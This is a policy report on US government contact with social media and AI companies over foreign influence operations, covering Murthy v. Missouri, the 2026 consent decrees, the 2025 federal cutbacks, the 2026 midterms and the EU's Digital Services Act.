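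The plaintiffs wanted a court order against future conduct, so Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, required them to show a substantial risk that one of these officials would soon cause a platform to restrict at least one plaintiff. But the platforms had their own reasons to moderate, had restricted similar posts before the officials got involved, and sometimes told the White House that a post broke no rules. The pressure had also eased considerably by the time the plaintiffs sued. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, made the best case, but even she could not show that the officials were likely to cause a platform to restrict her again.

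Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". For example, Doughty found that Twitter had created a streamlined process for the White House's "censorship requests". The evidence he cited was about an official who had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. Twitter had told the official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

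Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought Hines had shown enough and called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional". He warned that officials would learn that a coercive campaign may succeed if it is subtle. He also argued that platforms are easier to intimidate than newspapers, because they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust suits and need American diplomats to defend them abroad. This argument is serious, and AI companies that want federal contracts or favorable regulation are vulnerable in much the same way. But Alito deliberately based his case on pressure on Facebook over Covid-19 from the White House and the Surgeon General's office, not on the FBI's warnings about foreign operations, which are much closer to the cooperation at issue here.

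The Court did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment, and expressed no view on whether "significant encouragement" without a threat is enough for a violation. The Fifth Circuit defined such encouragement as active, meaningful control over a company's decisions, and thought CISA had probably exercised it without coercing anyone. If other courts agree, an agency that regularly advises a company on individual accounts could become responsible for what the company does.

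### The 2026 consent decrees

The Trump administration settled the Missouri and Daily Wire lawsuits in the spring of 2026 through consent decrees, which are agreements that a court approves and can enforce without ruling on who was right.

The Missouri decree is the narrower one. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' protected posts. It also bars the agencies from directing or vetoing the companies' moderation decisions. The decree lasts ten years and does not bind the White House or the FBI. It names five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube) and no AI chatbot. The three agencies may still tell companies that posts are wrong and give them information that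 they are "free to use as they wish". If an agency breaks the terms, the plaintiffs must give it at least 15 business days to fix the problem. After that, the court can only order it to withdraw the offending statement.

The plaintiffs describe a much larger result. The Office of Sen. Eric Schmitt's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt brought the case when he was Missouri's attorney general. His successor's office says the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts about Covid-19, the laptop and the 2020 election, but the passage about those posts only reports what the plaintiffs alleged. The decree also states that it is not an admission, except where its text explicitly says otherwise. The plaintiffs have a better argument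 in the decree's introduction, where the parties agree to terms "to prevent such censorship from recurring". This wording treats the censorship as a fact, but it expresses the parties' view, and Doughty held no trial to test it.

DiResta argues that the government's side wanted to lose. The Justice Department's (2026) announcement supports her, because in it the attorney general, whose department was defending the government, said that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies". DiResta has a stake in this, since she was the Stanford observatory's research manager when Jordan's committee investigated it. She slightly overstates her case when she writes that the decree preserves the agencies' right "to do what they actually did", because *Murthy* did not decide whether they had threatened anyone. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree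 (2026)*, the Washington Post's editorial board valued the decree as an example for future litigants to use against the government, which seems a fair estimate of its worth.

The *Consent Decree* (2026) in the Daily Wire case, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, binds only the State Department and lasts until January 31, 2036. The department may not use technology to knowingly suppress, demonetize or downgrade the protected speech of Americans or domestic media, or fund fact-checking and media-rating tools intended for that purpose. It also may not "request or recommend" that others use technology in this way. The decree therefore forbids some requests that the coercion test would allow because they carry no threat. It names no platforms, so a request to an AI company could also violate it.

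The department may still identify foreign threats, work on them with foreign governments and private groups, and recommend tools that show where foreign content came from. The decree's definition of domestic media excludes foreign actors wherever they are, so it doesn't protect a Russian site posing as an American newspaper. The Daily Wire's *State Dept Reaches Censorship Settlement With Daily Wire* presents the settlement as an agreement to dismantle a "censorship apparatus". DiResta thinks the settlement's main effect will be to make any work that might touch American speech legally and politically riskier. The department must certify its compliance to the outlets every year and investigate their complaints, so cautious officials may well avoid even work that the decree permits.

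### Applying the test to the five forms

Companies raise few First Amendment problems when they publish evidence of covert influence operations or share it with each other, because the amendment restrains the government, not companies. That would change if officials threatened a company to make it share. Companies can also usually choose whether to disclose evidence to a government, and the main risk of doing so is to users' privacy.

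A government tip is lawful if the company can safely ignore it. CISA's forwarded reports typically included a promise to take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on how the company responded. That promise weighs against a finding of coercion, but the Fifth Circuit still found significant encouragement. The laptop episode suggests that lawful tips can still do harm when they are vague. If an agency says that forty accounts log in from one office in St Petersburg, the platform can check its own records. A warning that the next big leak may be Russian gives the platform little to check and a reason to distrust true reporting.

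How much pressure a removal request puts on a company depends most on who sends it. A county clerk who asks Meta to take down a post with the wrong polling date has almost no power over Meta, and anyone can look up the right date. The same request from an agency reviewing one of Meta's mergers would be much harder to refuse.

The target of a request also matters. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, although it had held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda. A request to close a Russian operator's fake accounts is therefore easier to defend than a request to suppress the opinion those accounts repeat. Real Americans may share that opinion, as many do in the dispute over data centers.

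### A letter from Congress

In October 2026, senior Democrats responsible for intelligence and election oversight told social media companies and AI developers that election security was "backsliding". They asked for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). This comes closest to a removal request because officials were asking companies to act, but the request concerned general safeguards, not particular posts.

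By the coercion test, a letter like this is probably persuasion. Its senders were in the minority party and could not issue subpoenas or pass laws on their own. In 2023 a federal appeals court treated Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to Amazon about a Covid-19 book as persuasion, partly because a single senator has no power to punish a company. The wording also matters. In an earlier letter, from March 2026, Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that he would "strongly encourage" companies to adopt a list of measures, which is firm but not threatening. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A letter that linked the safeguards to an investigation or the loss of a contract could count as coercion.

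The authority factor is about to change. Democrats won both chambers in November and will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The same letter would be harder to ignore if it came from a committee chair, though it still wouldn't be unlawful in itself. Jordan's 2025 letters to AI companies were more forceful on this factor because he already chaired a committee that could issue subpoenas.

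The dispute over the talk show host Jimmy Kimmel is a clearer case for concern. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, criticized Kimmel and said the commission could act against his network, ABC. Critics cited *Vullo* and *Bantam Books*, according to the National Constitution Center's *How the Supreme Court ruled on press censorship cases*. Carr had regulatory authority, named a consequence and objected to a particular speaker, which is roughly the conduct the test is meant to identify.

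### The privacy of users' chats

When an AI company gives evidence to a government, it may hand over users' private conversations. The main federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally bars companies that serve the public from volunteering the contents of users' communications to outsiders, or users' account records to the government. Exceptions include the user's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and the protection of the company's own rights or property. Otherwise the government usually needs a warrant for contents, and a subpoena or court order for most records.

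The act lets companies give account records, but not contents, to private parties, so OpenAI can pass login data to Meta more easily than to the FBI. An appeals court held in 2011 that the act also protects foreign users, so these limits still apply when an operator is foreign.

It is unclear how far the act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it for email and remote data storage, and a person who prompts a model is not writing to another person. Companies already quote banned users' prompts in public reports, presumably relying on their terms of service or the exception for protecting their own business. The Fourth Amendment adds a limit, because a court may treat a company's search of its users' chats as the government's own if officials directed it. This also matters to users who aren't propagandists, because investigators looking for a covert network will read some of their chats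 too.

### Proposed safeguards

Civil liberties groups agree that officials may not threaten companies, but disagree about contact that stops short of a threat. FIRE, a free speech group, welcomed the Fifth Circuit's ruling, including its finding that officials had significantly encouraged removals. The Knight First Amendment Institute backed neither side in *Murthy*, according to its *Knight Institute Comments on Supreme Court Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri*, and wanted the Court to clarify the line between persuasion and coercion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepts that officials can have good reasons to contact platforms, but worries about agencies becoming part of the moderation process. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) puts more weight on letting election officials correct false information about voting. According to DiResta, Public Knowledge considers the Missouri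 decree too narrow and thinks it misses where the risk of jawboning now lies.

The Justice Department's 2024 rules on what the FBI tells social media companies about foreign influence are the most practical safeguard so far. The department adopted them after criticism from its inspector general. Under the rules, the FBI should have specific, credible facts that support high confidence in a foreign link before it shares a tip. It should not ask the company to act, and should make clear that the company is free to do nothing. A general warning like the one before the Hunter Biden laptop story would probably not have met this standard. But the rules are internal policy, so the department can drop them at any time, and a user whose account is removed cannot enforce them.

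FIRE has proposed a law that would make agencies disclose their contacts with platforms about users' posts, so that outsiders could check whether officials had kept to such limits. Schmitt has introduced a bill that would let citizens sue officials who censor them online, and another that would strip Section 230 protection from platforms that censor at the government's urging. The second bill would punish the company that officials had pressured, and might lead platforms to ignore sound evidence about a foreign network because they could lose that protection by acting on it.

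## What changed when the US government cut back, and what does the EU do instead?

Before the 2024 presidential election, federal agencies tracked foreign influence operations, warned companies and election officials about them, and publicly named those responsible. The Trump administration closed or shrank most of this work in 2025. By the November 2026 midterms, state officials could list services they had lost, but there is little evidence so far that foreign propaganda did more damage as a result. The European Union instead sets out platforms' duties in published law, which has also led to a dispute over censorship.

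### The 2024 arrangement

CISA worked mainly with the states. It ran a war room to exchange intelligence with state and local officials, updated reporters every few hours and taught the public about foreign disinformation, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, combined the intelligence agencies' information and published regular updates before the vote.

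The FBI dealt with the companies through its Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017. The task force passed on details of accounts that investigators had linked to foreign governments, often through the bureau's San Francisco office. In July 2023, the trial judge in the *Murthy* case restricted officials' contact with platforms. The order made an exception for tips about foreign operations, but the agencies stopped sending them anyway. Meta said that November that it had received none since July. The FBI had resumed by May 2024, not long before the cutbacks. Meta kept finding and removing foreign networks during the pause, so it could evidently manage without the tips, but a company with fewer investigators might have needed them more.

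The best-documented case from that election began on October 24, 2024, when a video spread on X that appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. County officials said the same day that it was fake. A day later, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly blamed Russia. They addressed the public and asked no company to remove anything. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that stages scenes with actors and spreads them through influencers.

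A week later Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, did ask Elon Musk and the heads of other platforms to remove a video, one in which a supposed Haitian immigrant boasted of voting several times. He made the request in public, so anyone could judge whether it was reasonable.

A third episode was more troubling. Iran hacked the Trump campaign that summer, and the agencies announced it in August. In September the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the campaign's research file on JD Vance, which had come from the hack. Meta blocked links to it under its rules on foreign leaks, and X suspended Klippenstein, citing Vance's personal details in the file. The companies were applying their own policies, but as with the Hunter Biden laptop story, they had restricted genuine material.

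### What companies promised in Munich

In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference to take "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated election deepfakes, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Seven more joined later.

The accord covers less than its publicity suggested. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines the problem as AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate or official, or that mislead voters about how to vote. It does not cover written text or address who is behind the content, so most of the output in OpenAI's recent cases, such as short comments under invented names, would fall outside it. The companies promised to share best practices and to explore "pathways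 to share" tools and technical signals with one another, but did not commit to exchanging evidence with governments.

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the 27 signatories said they had done. Most answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, but fewer than half filed an update on the accord's website, and only 12 replied to the Brennan Center. Across these three sources, they addressed on average about two-thirds of their eight commitments. Google gave specifics, including a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did. The Brennan Center took the companies' claims at face value, so its review measures how well they reported, and some may have done more or less than they said.

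### The cutbacks

The administration made its main cuts within seven months of taking office.

| Date | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Trump signed an order barring federal officials from unconstitutionally restricting Americans' speech, and told the attorney general to investigate the previous four years | The Biden administration had censored Americans under the guise of fighting misinformation |
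| February 5, 2025 | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force | To free resources and "end risks of further weaponization" |
| February 2025 | CISA put its disinformation staff and 10 regional election advisers on leave | Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had said CISA was "far off mission" |
| April 16, 2025 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center | It had spent public money on silencing Americans |
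| August 20, 2025 | Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced the end of the Foreign Malign Influence Center as a separate body | It duplicated other work, and the previous administration had used it to justify censorship |

NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* (2025) reported the FBI and CISA decisions. Congress had already let the Global Engagement Center's mandate lapse in December 2024, before Trump took office. The office Rubio later closed was a smaller successor to the center.

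The executive order mostly repeats what the First Amendment already forbids. The closures went further and were poorly matched to the censorship complaint. The strongest evidence of pressure concerned the White House and Covid-19 posts, while several of the closed offices focused on foreign governments. CISA had already stopped forwarding posts in 2022, and the Justice Department had tightened the rules for FBI tips in 2024. The administration has a better argument about the FBI, because the bureau gave the vague warnings that preceded the laptop story. Someone who doesn't trust an agency to follow its own rules may reasonably prefer to end the program.

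Trump also had a grievance against CISA, which had publicly contradicted his false claims about the 2020 election, and he dismissed its director. ProPublica (2026) found that he has since placed roughly two dozen people in positions that could affect elections, and that ten of them had actively worked to reverse the 2020 result. The White House says its changes make elections fairer and more secure, and keep noncitizens from voting.

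### Meta's turn

Meta, which had cooperated with officials more visibly than most companies, changed its position over the same period. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Representative Jim Jordan that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta over Covid-19 content, and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it. He also wrote that Meta itself had decided to remove posts. Critics usually quote the statement about pressure and supporters the one about Meta's decisions, though both statements can be true.

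On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States, replace it with notes written by users and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration. He also said he would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that wanted more censorship, and cited Europe as an example. Meta kept its ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior and has continued to enforce it.

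Trump had earlier threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked Trump that same day whether Meta was responding to his threats, he said "probably". Zuckerberg may have believed in the new policy, as he said he did. But if officials' hostility helped change what a platform allows, it led to less moderation. Critics of censorship who worry about political pressure on companies should worry about this kind of pressure too.

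### The 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first national election without most of the 2024 arrangement. *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (Landers, 2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff. Intelligence agencies were still following Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but the channels for passing warnings to election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

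Several state officials told the Associated Press that CISA no longer offered live exercises or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weak points. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testing. Maine's secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, called CISA's communications "sporadic and irregular" and wanted the government to restore intelligence briefings on foreign threats. These accounts appear in ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). At an April hearing hosted by House Democrats, officials from Michigan and Georgia said the cuts had strained relationships and could leave jurisdictions less prepared, according to Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026).

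On September 24, CISA published a 13-page plan listing the services it would still provide. The plan covered hacking, insider threats and bomb threats, but mentioned no specific 2026 threat from Russia, Iran or China. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said CISA had kept reviewing his state's websites for free throughout the second Trump term. His office had also hired a departing CISA adviser, which helped fill the gaps. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, though smaller jurisdictions had fewer resources to fall back on.

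Much of this concerns election interference, meaning attempts to disrupt voting or counting. The Council on Foreign Relations distinguishes it from influence, which tries to affect what voters and candidates think or do. Penetration tests, for example, help protect voter databases but don't address fake journalists. For covert influence operations, the relevant losses are the intelligence briefings, the FBI's tips to companies and the prompt public attributions.

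How the cutbacks affected the government's work with companies is less well documented. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that sources saw cooperation weaken between the federal government and both its industry partners and the states. Companies had not stopped sharing information with the government, as OpenAI's October disclosures to the authorities show. But an agency that has disbanded its specialist team may do less with the information it receives.

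A Russian operation tested the reduced system on October 20, when a new X account posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post immediately, and three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos about 12 hours later. One video reached roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

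Clemson's Media Forensics Hub and other research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, separately described a classified report on foreign meddling, which said Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine. In 2024 the agencies had told the public who made the Bucks County video. An official statement is likely to carry more weight with a county clerk or a local reporter than one from a university lab or two politicians from the same party. But it isn't clear that a government statement would have made X act faster.

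The videos are also hard to blame on the cutbacks, because Storm-1516 made very similar ones in 2024, when the whole arrangement was in place. NPR reported that the same Russian operations targeted elections in France and Germany in 2026 as well. Himes said there was no sign that foreign states could interfere with voting itself, or meant to. Democrats, the main targets of the Russian videos, won both chambers, but the videos may still have changed some votes or kept some people at home.

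The warnings from state officials mostly predate the vote and come largely from Democrats or from people who had worked with the programs the administration cut. They are good evidence of lost capacity, but showing harm would require finding an operation that spread further because a tip never arrived. That is difficult because outsiders rarely learn even about the tips that do arrive.

Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix (2026) in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*. Money alone would not restore the old relationships, because state officials have good reason to hesitate before sharing much with Washington. By July, they had to choose between following federal directives they distrusted and risking a criminal investigation, according to Johnson (2026) in *States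 are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*.

### The EU's published rules

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes legal duties on platforms, whereas the US relied on informal contact. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services could harm elections, including through fake accounts and automation, and must reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities can order a platform to act against illegal content, but they must give the legal basis for the order. When a platform removes a post, it generally has to tell the user why and offer an appeal. US federal law does not give Americans these rights when a platform closes their account after a private tip.

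The Act does not make false statements illegal. The EU addresses disinformation mainly through a voluntary 2022 code, which it made part of the Act's framework in July 2025. Signatories report regularly on what they do, and during elections they run a rapid system that lets fact-checkers and civil society groups flag urgent problems. X left the code in 2023.

The reports are long but not always informative. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists one covert network aimed at Europe that the company removed in the second half of 2025. The network operated in Poland and Belarus and had not yet built a real audience. Meta also says it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Readers can learn almost nothing about political deception from these totals, because fake accounts have many other uses, including spam and fraud. Meta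 adds that it is still evaluating how far the reported practices apply after its January 2025 announcements, so even with the code in place, it is unclear what the company will do in future.

The AI Act adds labeling duties, which lawmakers originally scheduled to start in August 2026. Companies that make generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Covert operators will not label their own work. The exception for reviewed text would also have helped Iran's invented journalists, whose articles went through editors at real publications. Machine-readable marks are more promising because the duty falls on the AI company, but an operator can often remove them or use a model that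 never adds them.

Published law has not ended informal pressure in Europe. In August 2024, before Musk interviewed Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton sent Musk a public letter reminding him of ongoing proceedings against X and warning that the EU would use its full powers if necessary. Breton had authority over the company and hinted at consequences for a particular broadcast. Both would count heavily against him under the American coercion test. The Commission said he had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president.

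Romania's 2024 presidential election shows the limits of the EU's Digital Services Act in an emergency. The act was already in force that December, when Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok less than two weeks after the annulment, too late for that vote. Romanian journalists then reported that a mainstream domestic party had paid for one of the campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. Canceling an election is far more drastic than removing accounts, and the evidence for canceling this one looked less clear afterwards.

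### Washington's objection

US officials regard the European system as censorship of American companies and, indirectly, of Americans. Vance told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that European governments were retreating from free speech, and cited Romania as an example. The argument has some force because a duty to reduce "risks" to public debate is vague, the fines are large, and a cautious company may remove lawful posts or apply Europe's standards everywhere because that is simpler. European officials reply that the law applies to every large platform operating in Europe, wherever it is based, and that other laws define which speech is illegal.

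The first fine under the Act gives the American complaint little support. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for selling verification badges in a way that misled users, keeping a deficient advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. It did not order X to take down any opinion. All three faults also make covert operations harder to spot, because impostors benefit from misleading badges and investigators need ad records and data to trace them.

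Rubio's State Department responded later that month by barring Breton and four European campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the United States. It accused them of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. The accusation has some basis in Breton's case, because he had held regulatory power. The campaigners had no such power, and urging a platform to change its rules is itself a form of speech.

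### What Americans want from the government

Americans' views on government action against false information have shifted with events. In December 2016, Pew Research Center found that 45% thought politicians and the government had a great deal of responsibility for stopping made-up news. Since 2018, Pew has asked people to choose whether the government should take steps to restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or whether that freedom should be protected, even if false information gets published.

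In 2018, 39% chose government action, including 37% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats. By 2021 the total had risen to 48%, but the parties had split, with 65% of Democrats and only 28% of Republicans in favor. Support peaked at 55% in 2023, including 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. In early 2025, just after Trump returned to office, it slipped to 51%, as Democratic support fell to roughly six in ten and Republican support rose slightly to a little over four in ten. One likely reason is that people are more comfortable with this power when their own party holds it.

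These figures are weak evidence of what people think about covert influence operations, because Pew asked about false information and did not mention foreign governments or fake identities. Someone who opposes government limits on false posts could still want the FBI to warn Meta about a Russian network.
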